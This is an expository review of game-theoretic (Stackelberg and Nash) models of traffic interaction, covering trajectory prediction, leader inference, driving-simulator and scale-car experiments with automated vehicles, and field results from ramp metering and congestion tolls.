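Errors for pedestrians fell by between a third and more than half. The social force model had the advantage that the cars in its runs followed their real paths. But the game model also has more kinds of force and different settings for different groups of pedestrians, so the game may account for only part of the improvement.

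These figures also measure fit rather than prediction, because Johora and colleagues set the parameters using the same scenes and based each road user's destination and preferred speed on the real path. The payoffs also differed between places. Four of the ten game parameters, including the weight on the other player's speed, were zero for Dalian but not for Hamburg or Ohio.

### Against a neural network

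In *Trajectory Modelling in Shared Spaces*, Cheng, Johora and colleagues ran a harder test of the same kind of Stackelberg model, with the car as leader, and compared it with a neural network trained directly on recordings. Each model predicted the rest of a scene from its first three seconds. The 89 test scenes, 67 from Hamburg and 22 from Dalian, were not used for training.

In Hamburg the network was more accurate for about the first 12 seconds, after which its errors grew faster than the game model's. In Dalian, where the scenes were shorter and more crowded, the network was clearly better on every measure. Merging planners use predictions for only the next few seconds, so the network would be the better choice on accuracy alone.

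The game model kept road users apart better than the network did. In one Hamburg scene, both models correctly predicted that two pedestrians would cross before a car, but in the network's prediction the car nearly hit them. The game model's road users, however, behaved too much alike and kept going straight when real people turned. Both models struggled with dense crowds.

Newer predictors combine the two approaches. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes GameFormer, which builds the structure of a game into a transformer neural network. M2I, another learned predictor, labels one road user the influencer and the other the reactor, and predicts the reactor's path given the influencer's. These roles resemble those of a leader and a follower, but the influencer need not anticipate the reaction, and M2I does not require payoffs.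 The 2026 review also calls for tests of whether game models settle on realistic equilibria in unfamiliar conditions, where they might have an advantage over networks that depend on their training data.

### Inferring who leads

Which car leads is not always obvious, even with a full recording. If one driver tailgates another, the driver in front may speed up to make room, or slow down in the knowledge that the tailgater will not risk a crash. Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, estimate the leader as follows:

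1. Keep 50 or 100 guesses, each consisting of the cars' positions and speeds and the name of a leader.
2. For each guess, solve a feedback Stackelberg game over the next second or so with that leader.
3. Compare the predicted movement with the observed one, and give more weight to guesses that match.
4. Add up the weight behind each leader to get a probability. Allow a 2% chance of a change of leader at each step.

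The test used simulated movements, not recordings. In a game with a known leader, the method at first rated the wrong player as more likely to be the leader. Its estimates were correct from about 1.5 to 3.5 seconds and completely uncertain after 4.5 seconds. The early estimates were wrong because the method did not predict far enough ahead for leadership to affect the predicted paths, and the late uncertainty came from noise.

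In a passing maneuver, the inferred leader switched from the car in front to the car overtaking it, as ideas about right of way would suggest. But the car in front held a constant speed, so it was not responding to anything. The inference cannot be checked because the scene has no true leader.

The method also assumes that the payoffs are known. Khan and Fridovich-Keil found that it still identified the expected leader in a merge where one driver's payoffs were slightly wrong. But the method is far too slow for a moving car. In the merge, each guess took about a second per step, so 100 guesses would take about 100 seconds per step unless they ran in parallel. Liu and colleagues avoid this delay by using a pre-trained neural network in their merging controller, which they tested against recorded highway traffic.

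### One movement, several explanations

Models with different combinations of roles, payoffs and errors can explain the same movement equally well. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem.

Take the last step of the two-car spacing game, with the cars 10 meters too close. If the front car leads, it moves 2 meters and the rear car moves 4. Now suppose that nobody leads, but moving costs the front car twice as much. The two drivers minimize

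$$2u^2+(10-u-v)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad v^2+(10-u-v)^2,$$

and the Nash equilibrium is again u = 2 and v = 4. The two models agree for every starting distance, so any number of recordings of this situation would leave open whether the front driver is exploiting the rear driver's response or simply dislikes changing speed.

Merges are ambiguous in the same way. If the merging car goes and the lane car yields, the merging driver may have led, or the two drivers may have settled on one of the game's two Nash equilibria. The lane driver may even have led, if that driver values being polite at more than 2 points.

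Doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves P(a) unchanged, so a researcher has to fix the scale of the payoffs before interpreting λ. A low λ may reflect wrong payoffs instead of careless drivers.

Even when the game is modeled correctly, a single choice is weak evidence of a driver's motives. Suppose, as in the earlier gap example, that letting a car into a gap of t seconds costs the lane driver 4/t and closing the gap costs 2. A selfish driver would close a 1-second gap. A driver who brakes instead may find braking less costly than assumed, may have made a mistake, or may care about the other driver. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) models the last possibility by having the follower put weight α on the leader's payoff and 1 − α on their own. If being shut out costs the merging driver 4, a lane driver who brakes must have an α of at least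 1/3. If the same driver later refuses to let a car into a gap of 0.8 seconds, α must be below about 0.43. These limits assume that the driver never makes a mistake.

### Observations that would separate the models

The most useful recordings are those for which the models make different predictions. If the rear car in the spacing game is replaced by a heavy truck whose cost of changing speed is four times as high, a front driver who leads will expect less help and move 3.9 meters, while one who merely dislikes changing speed will move 2.9 meters. Comparing recordings of the same front drivers ahead of cars and ahead of trucks could therefore distinguish the two, provided the drivers' own costs stay the same.

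Events that affect only one driver also help show who is responding to whom. If a car brakes for a pothole that the driver behind cannot see, a later change by the second car is probably a response. Blocked views help too, because a driver who is counting on a response should act differently when the other driver cannot see the move. Models that fit the data similarly may also generate different strategies, and *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) compares Nash models with models of limited reasoning on that basis.

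Situations in which models of a driver predict different responses may be rare in ordinary traffic, but a researcher who controls one of the cars can create them. For example, trying to enter a 1-second gap reveals more about whether a driver is considerate than trying to enter a 3-second gap, which almost everyone would allow. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023) generalizes this by having the leader choose the trajectory for which competing models of the follower predict the most different responses. Its simulated drivers go slower than a suggested speed, match it or exceed it. People can also act as the follower in a driving simulator, as they did in a study for *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023).

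## Experiments with human drivers and physical vehicles

When researchers program one of the cars, they know the strategy it is committed to, and they can have the same person drive past it repeatedly.

### Learning the odds from past encounters

In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues studied a mixed commitment whose probabilities the follower has to learn from experience. The leader uses the same probabilities in every encounter, as a car running one version of its software might. The follower counts the leader's past actions and responds as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. Karabag and colleagues define the inferability gap as the leader's loss compared with facing a follower who knows the probabilities.

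Suppose a driver wants to turn left out of a side road while an automated car approaches on the main road. The table lists the automated car's payoff first.

| | Driver stops | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Automated car goes | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The −8 represents an emergency stop. A driver who stops for a car that keeps going runs out of time to make the turn. If the car stops with probability p, a driver who knows p averages 2p by stopping and 1 by going, so the driver stops when p is above 1/2. The car then averages 2(1 − p). Its best commitment is to stop just over half the time, which gives it an average of almost 1.

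Suppose the driver has met the car only once. About half of such drivers saw it keep going, so they expect it to do that again, and they go. In half of those cases the car goes too and has to make an emergency stop. The car's average payoff in this second encounter is about −1.5. The next table gives this payoff for several values of p.

| Chance that the car stops | Driver knows the odds | Second encounter | Fourteenth encounter |
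|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.98 | −1.42 | −1.33 |
| 60% | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car that stops in 60% of encounters is still losing at the fourteenth, because a driver who has met it 13 times has a 23% chance of having seen it go more often than stop.

The general bound depends on how random the leader's strategy x is, which Karabag and colleagues measure by

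$$\nu(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}.$$

This is 0 for a leader that always does the same thing. With two actions it is largest at even odds. After k − 1 encounters, the typical error in the follower's tally is $\nu(x)/\sqrt{k-1}$. Suppose the follower makes mistakes according to the formula with λ that Sarkar and Czarnecki used. If the leader has m actions and the follower has n, an error in the tally shifts the follower's choice probabilities by at most $\lambda\sqrt{mn}/2$ times as much. That shift changes the leader's payoff by at most $\sqrt n/2$ times its own size. Multiplying the three gives a limit on the inferability gap $G_k$ in encounter k, with each player's payoffs scaled to span a range of 1:

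$$G_k(x)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda\, n\sqrt{m}\;\nu(x)}{4\sqrt{k-1}}.$$

For a follower who never makes mistakes, the limit is instead

$$G_k(x)\ \le\ \frac{\nu(x)}{d(x)\sqrt{k-1}},$$

where d(x) is the distance from the leader's odds to the nearest odds at which the follower's best reply changes. In the turning game, ν/d is 4.9 for the 60% car and 0.75 for the 90% car. The gap cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the limit tells the designer of the 60% car nothing until the driver has seen it 24 times.

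A follower can take very long to learn the leader's odds if they are close to the tipping point. For a game with the same payoffs as the signal game, Karabag and colleagues prove that an operator whose odds are within ε of 1/2 needs on the order of 1/ε² encounters before its loss falls to ε. For example, an operator who favors the side road on 51% of days would get 0.49 from a driver who knew the odds. After 99 days, a driver who relies on the tally of past days takes the side road only about 58% of the time, so the operator gets 0.28.

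A leader risks less when the players' interests nearly coincide, because it can then commit to a single action without losing much, and when their interests are nearly opposed, because the follower's mistakes then help it. Traffic usually falls between these two cases, as the merging game does. A car can also seem random when it follows a fixed rule. Its software may stop it whenever a pedestrian is within an exact distance, but a pedestrian who cannot judge that distance sees the car stop only some of the time.

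### Twenty-four drivers at a T-intersection

Karabag and colleagues had people play the turning game in a driving simulator with a video-game steering wheel and pedals. The six types of automated car stopped 10%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each of the 24 participants, aged 19 to 31, met two of these types, 15 times each, and tried to earn as many points as possible. Before each encounter, they estimated the chance that the car would stop and rated their confidence, and afterward they saw the result.

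Most participants initially guessed 50%. The average estimate then moved toward the true value for most types of car, and did so quickly for the 10% and 90% cars. Estimates for the less predictable cars varied more. Two participants kept putting the 10% car's chance of stopping well over half, although it had rarely stopped for them.

The 75% and 90% cars both earned more than the 60% car, as the tally calculation predicts. The 60% car averaged below zero, so it would have done better to stop every time.

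Cars that stopped less than half the time did better than theory predicts. If every driver had known how often these cars stopped and had gone, the cars would have averaged between −4.8 and −7.2. But some drivers misjudged how often the cars stopped, and participants also tended to stop even when a car's record gave them reason to go. When a driver stopped instead of going, the car earned 2 instead of −8.

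The comparison between the 60% car and the more predictable ones is the most useful result, though there were only eight people per type on average. The study is weaker evidence about how drivers learn, because asking for a percentage before every encounter encourages people to keep a tally, which few drivers do in everyday traffic.

### Planners that count on a reaction

The car at the T-intersection chose its action at random, without accounting for the particular driver. Other researchers have tested planners that anticipate the driver's reaction.

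In an early study, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) modeled the human driver as responding optimally to the automated car (*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*). They estimated the driver's payoffs by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, describes the method as an approximate way of solving the interaction as a Stackelberg game.

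Sadigh and colleagues' planner merged in front of a human driver and relied on the person to brake, whereas a planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle merges behind it. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to the third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. These maneuvers came out of the optimization and were not programmed as signals. The user study suggested that people responded as intended.

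Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, added moves that test the driver, such as inching forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver will let the car through. The car learned about a person's driving style or attention significantly better this way than by only watching.

People may react differently once they know what an automated car will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with 45 people online and 10 who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Each time, the car solved a new Stackelberg game in which it earned points for slowing the person down, while the person earned points for making progress without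 crashing or leaving the road.

Online participants chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. On the highway and at the intersection, they passed significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first. There was no significant increase at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The ten drivers got significantly farther in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. The average gain across the 30 pairs of first and last drives was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the gains, a large effect.

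The drivers had practiced without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so better steering is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. They seem to have learned when the car would cut in and passed it beforehand. The planner incorrectly modeled their response as the same every time. A follower who can predict the leader's move may act before it, in which case the assumed order of moves no longer holds.

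### Predictable or unpredictable

Sagheb and colleagues concluded that a robot should be harder to predict. They gave a drone an extra reward for keeping people unsure whether it was trying to avoid collisions. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Eleven people walked back and forth across its path, 25 times with this drone and 25 times with an ordinary Stackelberg drone that always yielded at the same distance.

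The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up, which the researchers interpreted as people giving way more. But this measure depends partly on the drone's own rule, since a drone that sometimes refuses to yield until the last moment may back up less even if people walk the same way. The ordinary drone backed up more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

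Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had the planner also model how people adapt. The planner continually estimates two hidden quantities, the person's current strategy and how that strategy changes in response to the car. It then chooses actions that account for later encounters.

Twenty people each drove 180 trials, 30 with each of three planners on a highway and 30 with each at an intersection. One planner modeled human adaptation, one was the ordinary Stackelberg planner, and one was the ordinary planner with random disturbances added to its actions. All three slowed people down or made them yield at first, but only the planner that modeled adaptation kept doing so. People made significantly less progress against it in both settings. It had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection,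 and about as many as the version with random disturbances on the highway.

Random disturbances alone were therefore not enough. Participants rated the adaptive planner harder to predict and said they changed their own driving more because of it. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat the 600 drives per planner and setting as independent, although only 20 people took part.

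These results seem to contradict the T-intersection study, in which predictable cars did better. The payoffs explain most of the difference. At the T-intersection, a driver who misjudges the car can force an emergency stop, which is the worst outcome for the car. In the experiments of Sagheb and colleagues, the car earns points by slowing down a person who earns points for speed. Their interests are opposed except that both want to avoid a crash, so the car gains from being unpredictable, as in matching pennies. A merging car that only wants to get into the lane is closer to the T-intersection case. It is also clearly objectionable for a car on a public road to keep other drivers unsure whether it will avoid hitting them.

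### Drivers who push back

Drivers who expect an automated car to be careful may take advantage of it. In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) asked people in a simulator whether they would merge ahead of an approaching vehicle. Under time pressure, they accepted gaps significantly more often in front of highly automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. A planner that bases its predictions on recordings of human drivers would therefore underestimate how often people cut in ahead of it.

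A leader can respond to drivers who bully it by committing to punish them afterward, although this also hurts the leader. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for computing the punishment that leaves the punisher best off among those that hurt the other player enough, assuming that the other player replies optimally. In the experiment, a virtual self-driving car with this policy discouraged people from bullying it. This is more promising than keeping people confused, because the policy works better the more clearly drivers understand it.

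### Points instead of danger

All the drivers in these simulators were playing for points, which probably made them bolder than they would be on a road. At the T-intersection, a driver who went earned 1 point whether the automated car stopped normally or had to brake hard, so only the automated car was penalized for the danger. Unlike drivers on a road, the participants with video-game wheels did not feel the car brake. Most participants were young, and 16 of the 20 in the 2025 driving study had played racing games.

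The samples are large enough to show strong average tendencies but far too small to detect rare, dangerous reactions. If drivers reacted dangerously once in every 1,000 encounters, the T-intersection study, with 720 encounters, would have about an even chance of recording no such reaction. Encounters with the same car were also repeated much faster than on a road, and a person who meets a car 15 times in a row learns its habits sooner than a commuter who meets it occasionally among hundreds of others.

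### Two small cars at a crossing

Experiments with physical vehicles expose the software to real delays and sensor errors, usually without a human driver. Kataria and colleagues tested Nash and Stackelberg controllers in a numerical simulation and then on their one-tenth-scale cars, with two cars approaching a crossing on straight paths.

The Nash controller adds up both cars' costs, counting the collision penalty once, and picks the pair of accelerations with the lowest total. For these cost functions, that pair is always a Nash equilibrium. The Stackelberg controller uses nested enumeration and breaks ties in the leader's favor. The table compares the outcomes and lists the longest time any decision took on the cars' onboard computer.

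| Controllers | Simulation | Scale cars | Longest computation on scale cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal starts | Both stop | Both stop | 0.11 ms |
| Nash, unequal starts | One goes first | One goes first | 0.13 ms |
| One leader, one follower, equal starts | Leader goes first | Leader goes first | 0.76 ms |
| Two leaders | One yields | Collision | 0.70 ms |
| Two followers | – | Both stop | 0.70 ms |

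With equal starts, the Nash cars avoided each other but never crossed the intersection. The way the program breaks ties may be part of the cause. Each car solves the game for itself, and if the plans "I go first" and "you go first" have the same total cost, the program keeps whichever it finds first. Two cars with identical programs that each list their own options first would then choose the same role. A small difference in starting conditions resolved the deadlock. In the simulation, one car had a higher starting speed, and on the floor, one car started 1.2 meters from the intersection and the other 1.0 meter.

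Agreeing on roles also settled who went first, but it was not always the leader. When the follower had a large enough head start, the collision penalty outweighed the leader's gain from going first, so the leader yielded.

In the simulated two-leader run, the smallest distance between the two cars' centers was 0.023 meters, compared with at least 1.26 meters in every other simulated run. A full-size car is about 1.8 meters wide, so one-tenth-scale cars are about 0.18 meters wide and would overlap with their centers 0.023 meters apart. Kataria and colleagues nevertheless describe the run as safely resolved because one car's speed fell to zero, and they attribute the physical cars' crash to noisy estimates of position and speed.

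The simulation tracks each car's position along its path but does not stop two cars from occupying the same space. One car may have stopped in the middle of the crossing and the other driven through it. Either way, the simulation had already predicted a crash, which went unnoticed because the reported outcome was based on which car slowed down. Sensor noise may well matter for these controllers, but this pair of runs does not show that it does.

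Replanning 100 times a second did not help when both vehicles acted as leader. Each probably kept predicting that the other was about to brake, because solving the game again with the same mistaken roles gives the same answer.

Replanning helped against a car that ignored the game. When the other car held a constant speed, the controlled car yielded even when it was the leader. When the other car approached fast and then braked, a leader went ahead once the crossing was free, but a follower and a car using a Nash strategy stayed where they were. A wrong belief about roles can therefore cause delays as well as reduce safety.

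The longest decision took 0.76 milliseconds to compute, well within the 10-millisecond cycle. Stackelberg decisions averaged about 0.28 milliseconds and Nash decisions about 0.04. These times are for two cars that each choose one acceleration and hold it for 1.5 seconds. If each car chose among five accelerations, adding two more cars would multiply the number of combinations by 25. If the computing time per combination stayed the same, the longest decision would then take 19 milliseconds, almost twice the cycle.

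Kataria and colleagues list one outcome for each arrangement of the physical cars and do not report how often they repeated it, so the table doesn't show how reliable the safe outcomes are. Scale also matters. The moving cars in the simulation traveled at around 0.4 meters per second, so looking 1.5 seconds ahead covered about 0.6 meters. A full-size car traveling at 30 meters per second and braking hard at 7 meters per second squared needs about 4.3 seconds and 64 meters to stop. Looking only 1.5 seconds ahead at that speed would cover 45 meters, so a planner would detect some collisions too late to prevent them.

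## Evidence from roads in operation

No published account shows a ramp meter, routing service or automated vehicle running a Stackelberg controller on a public road. Developers rarely describe their planning software in full, so one may be in use without having been announced. Documented tests have used only simulators, test vehicles and small models, such as the cars of Kataria and colleagues.

### How far the designs have traveled

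*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys Stackelberg designs for merging, changing lanes, overtaking and roundabouts. One roundabout design ran in real time on physical control hardware, but the traffic was simulated. According to the survey, a merging controller that acts as leader needs reliable models of how followers respond.

Game-theoretic planning of any kind has seen limited adoption in automated driving, according to *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Simple rule-based planners already handle routine traffic almost perfectly and struggle mainly in dense cities, where a car has to influence others to get into traffic. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues' planner approximates a Nash equilibrium. It keeps comparing the game with an ordinary motion predictor, and relies less on the game when the predictor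 better explains what a nearby driver is doing. They tested it in a simulator built from recorded driving. Another research team has driven a full-size vehicle with a planner that looks for a Nash equilibrium at intersections.

*Lab2Car* (2024) describes a way to run research planners on real cars. Its developers took one planner, based on a classic path-search method, onto public roads in the pick-up and drop-off areas of Las Vegas casinos. They tested a second planner on a private track and then kept it off public roads.

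Papageorgiou and colleagues wrote in a 2003 review that ramp metering which optimizes a whole freeway had not yet been tried in the field. By 2016 Caltrans, California's transportation department, was testing a coordinated controller on 11 ramps along nine miles of State Route 99 in Sacramento. The controller calculated the metering rates that would maximize distance traveled and minimize time spent, and a five-week trial improved the freeway's efficiency in the morning peak by about 7%. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports a field deployment of speed limits set by a learning program. Predicting how traffic will flow is a different task from predicting how drivers will change their routes in response to these controls.

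The closest example of a road authority acting as a deliberate leader did not use game theory. In 1986, Washington State used delays at ramp meters on State Route 520 to discourage drivers from cutting through streets near homes and schools, and drivers diverted (Grzybowska, Wijayaratna and colleagues, 2021, *Ramp Metering Strategy Implementation*).

### A meter that makes no predictions

Any authority that posts a rule has a leader's role once drivers adapt to it, whatever software runs the signal. Ordinary meters therefore provide some evidence about the model. The most widely cited local rule is ALINEA, which Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville, in *ALINEA*, first tried on a ramp of the Paris ring road. One detector just past the ramp measures occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is above it. The meter then sets

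$$r(k)=r(k-1)+K_R\,[\hat o-o(k)],$$

where r(k) is the number of cars per hour it admits in interval k, o(k) is the latest occupancy and $\hat o$ is the target. In Paris the target was 29%, at which the freeway carried as much traffic as it could, and $K_R$ was 70 cars an hour. If the detector reads 32%, the meter admits 210 fewer cars an hour in the next interval, and it keeps cutting until the reading returns to 29%.

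The Paris signal let in about 180 fewer cars an hour than the rule specified, and the feedback corrected for this automatically. It would also adjust to a change in drivers' routes. If some drivers switched to another ramp, occupancy would fall and the meter would let in more cars. A rule like this can respond to the followers' choices without predicting them. But it cannot choose between outcomes, so if traffic settled at the worse of two equilibria, as it could in the earlier example with a signal and a cross street, the rule would not move it to the better one.

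ALINEA's field record is good but uneven. Smulders and Middelham (1991) found that it served more traffic at Amsterdam's Coen Tunnel than the Dutch authority's own rule, though speeds varied more. On four ramps of Amsterdam's ring road, Middelham, Taale and van Velzen (1995), in *EUROCOR*, compared both rules with conditions before three of the meters were installed. ALINEA cut delay on the freeway and ramps by 19%, while the Dutch rule made traffic worse. The Dutch rule relied mainly on upstream flow, like the local rule used as a baseline in Taale's simulations. Better feedback might therefore have achieved some of the 25–42% gain from anticipatory control in those simulations.

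In Tel Aviv, ALINEA raised the average time on the ramp from 15 to 59 seconds, but total time spent fell by 2.6% while vehicles covered 3.3% more distance. Bielefeldt, Ben Shabat and colleagues found in *EURAMP (European Ramp Metering Project). Deliverable 6.3* that in Utrecht, part of the same European project, delays on the ramps outweighed the time saved. The Paris results are harder to interpret. Grzybowska and colleagues report that three versions of ALINEA all beat no control, but by their figures the best version cut travel times by 0.9% compared with no control and by 3.5% compared with ordinary ALINEA, which would make ordinary ALINEA worse than no control.

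Linking traffic control devices can help even when none of them acts as leader. When Caltrans connected a ramp meter to a nearby traffic signal, delay at the intersection fell by 7%, the ramp queue stayed on the ramp, and freeway traffic did not get worse. In Portland, Oregon, a coordinated system shortened waits on the ramps compared with fixed timings but increased delay on the freeway.

### Switching off the Twin Cities' meters

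Minnesota provided the most informative test of ramp metering. The state had installed about 430 ramp meters in Minneapolis and St. Paul, and waits of more than four minutes had made them unpopular. On October 16, 2000, after a week's notice, it switched them off for six weeks (eight, by some accounts). Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* compared five weeks of data from before the shutdown with five weeks during it on four freeway corridors. The table gives peak-period averages.

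| | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway speed (mph) | 53.5 | 46.1 |
| Freeway travel time (minutes) | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Standard deviation of that time (minutes) | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Time on the ramp (minutes) | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Vehicles per freeway corridor | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Vehicles per parallel street | 2,459 | 2,402 |

Metering cut freeway travel time by about 2.45 minutes but added about 2.3 minutes on the ramp, so a driver who waited at a meter and then drove the whole test segment saved about nine seconds. The 46% of peak travelers who did not normally face a working meter got the full freeway time savings.

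Cambridge Systematics estimated the region's annual benefit at $40 million, of which only $247,000 came from shorter average travel times. More predictable trips accounted for $25 million and avoided crashes for $18 million. The bilevel metering designs minimize total time spent, an objective that would have missed almost all of the benefit the consultants counted. Their split is sensitive to small errors, however, because the saving in average time is a small difference between two large quantities. *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, which studied afternoon peaks during the same shutdown, valued the gain in predictability at only about 37% of the gain in average time.

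*Ramp Meters on Trial* found that metering on US Route 169 helped drivers who traveled more than three exits and hurt those making shorter trips. This matches the earlier calculation, in which through drivers gain because town drivers wait.

It is much less clear how drivers changed their routes. In each peak, the freeways carried about 1,270 fewer vehicles per corridor, but transit ridership did not noticeably change and the parallel streets carried no more traffic on average. Individual streets changed more. On Interstate 94 eastbound in the afternoon, the freeway lost 973 vehicles while two parallel streets gained 515 between them, and some commuters left earlier. On the same freeway westbound in the morning, one parallel street gained 465 vehicles and the other lost 438, so part of this may be ordinary variation. Cambridge Systematics thinks most of the missing traffic moved to other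 hours or to streets where traffic was not counted. A jammed freeway also carries fewer cars, so a lower count does not by itself show that drivers chose to go elsewhere.

Drivers also responded in a way that the models leave out, by complaining until the state gave way. In a survey afterward, about 80% favored metering in some form, but the share who wanted the system modified had grown. Minnesota then adopted a method that strictly limits the wait at each ramp. An authority is committed to its metering plan from day to day, but only as long as the public tolerates it.

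### Tolls and route advice

Stockholm's toll came close to a controlled experiment. The city charged drivers to cross into or out of its center from January to July 2006, dropped the charge, and reintroduced it permanently in August 2007. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth both times, and much of the lost traffic returned in between. Drivers responded quickly, and the effect was largely reversible, which is roughly what a leader needs to plan around their response. The drop in total traffic does not show whether each driver was choosing a best response, since many kinds of behavior could produce it.

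Drivers also respond to congestion itself. Amsterdam installed its first meter at the Coen Tunnel because so many drivers were using the ramp to bypass the freeway queue. Papageorgiou and colleagues argue that a meter may push some drivers onto city streets early in the rush hour, but that the freeway then carries more traffic and draws back others who had left it to avoid congestion. They cite a field evaluation in Paris that found better conditions on both the ring road and the streets beside it.

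Advice that makes a driver's own trip slower is a harder test of compliance, and the systems their review describes avoid giving it. About 350 electronic signs on the Paris ring road and its approaches displayed current travel times and left the choice of route to the driver. Most drivers said in questionnaires that they preferred information to instructions. Where a system recommends a route, Papageorgiou and colleagues think that it must not make those who comply worse off, or drivers will stop trusting it. Such advice can bring traffic closer to a Wardrop equilibrium, but we cannot learn from it how many people would accept a slower trip for the common good. These systems therefore provide no figure to compare with the compliant share needed in theory, which was half of all traffic in the two-road example.

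### Separating anticipation from everything else

Even a large before-and-after difference can mislead. In the Twin Cities, crashes on the metered freeways rose 82%, from 261 to 476, when the ramp meters were turned off. But the days were also getting shorter and the weather worse, and 377 crashes would have happened anyway, as estimated from past years. Relative to that estimate, the increase attributable to the shutdown was 26%.

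Morning speeds in Brisbane were 7% higher with the new coordinated ramp meters than in the same months a year earlier, but engineers were upgrading the equipment during the earlier period, and the roadworks may have slowed traffic. Comparing the same months controls for season but not for other changes during the year. In the Twin Cities, the US Department of Transportation notes that freeway speeds fell by 5–10% between 2000 and 2001, compared with 14% when the ramp meters were shut down.

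These studies compare ramp metering with no metering, or one metering rule with another. None of them tests whether an authority does better when it anticipates drivers' responses. A road test could do so by running two versions of the same optimizer, one that assumes drivers keep their current routes and departure times and one that predicts how they will change them. Everything else, including the detectors, the limits on ramp queues and the objective, would stay the same. A third period with ALINEA would show whether either version performs well enough to justify its added complexity.

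The versions would have to alternate in random order, in blocks long enough for drivers to adapt, since switching every day would hide the effect. Suppose each block lasts six weeks and total delay varies by 5% between blocks for unrelated reasons. Detecting a true difference of 4% would then take about 13 blocks of each version, or three years on one corridor and nine months on four. A difference of 25%, like the smaller of the two gains in Taale's simulations, would be obvious after two blocks of each. Delay would have to be measured on ramps and town streets as well as the freeway, or an authority could appear to succeed by moving delay to roads that weren't measured.

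The same comparison would be quicker for an automated car, because nearly every merge involves a new driver. The software could switch its model of other drivers' reactions on or off at random before each merge, with the same safety limits in both cases. Researchers would also need to record how hard the other driver braked, since a car that forces its way in will always look efficient if only its own travel time is measured.
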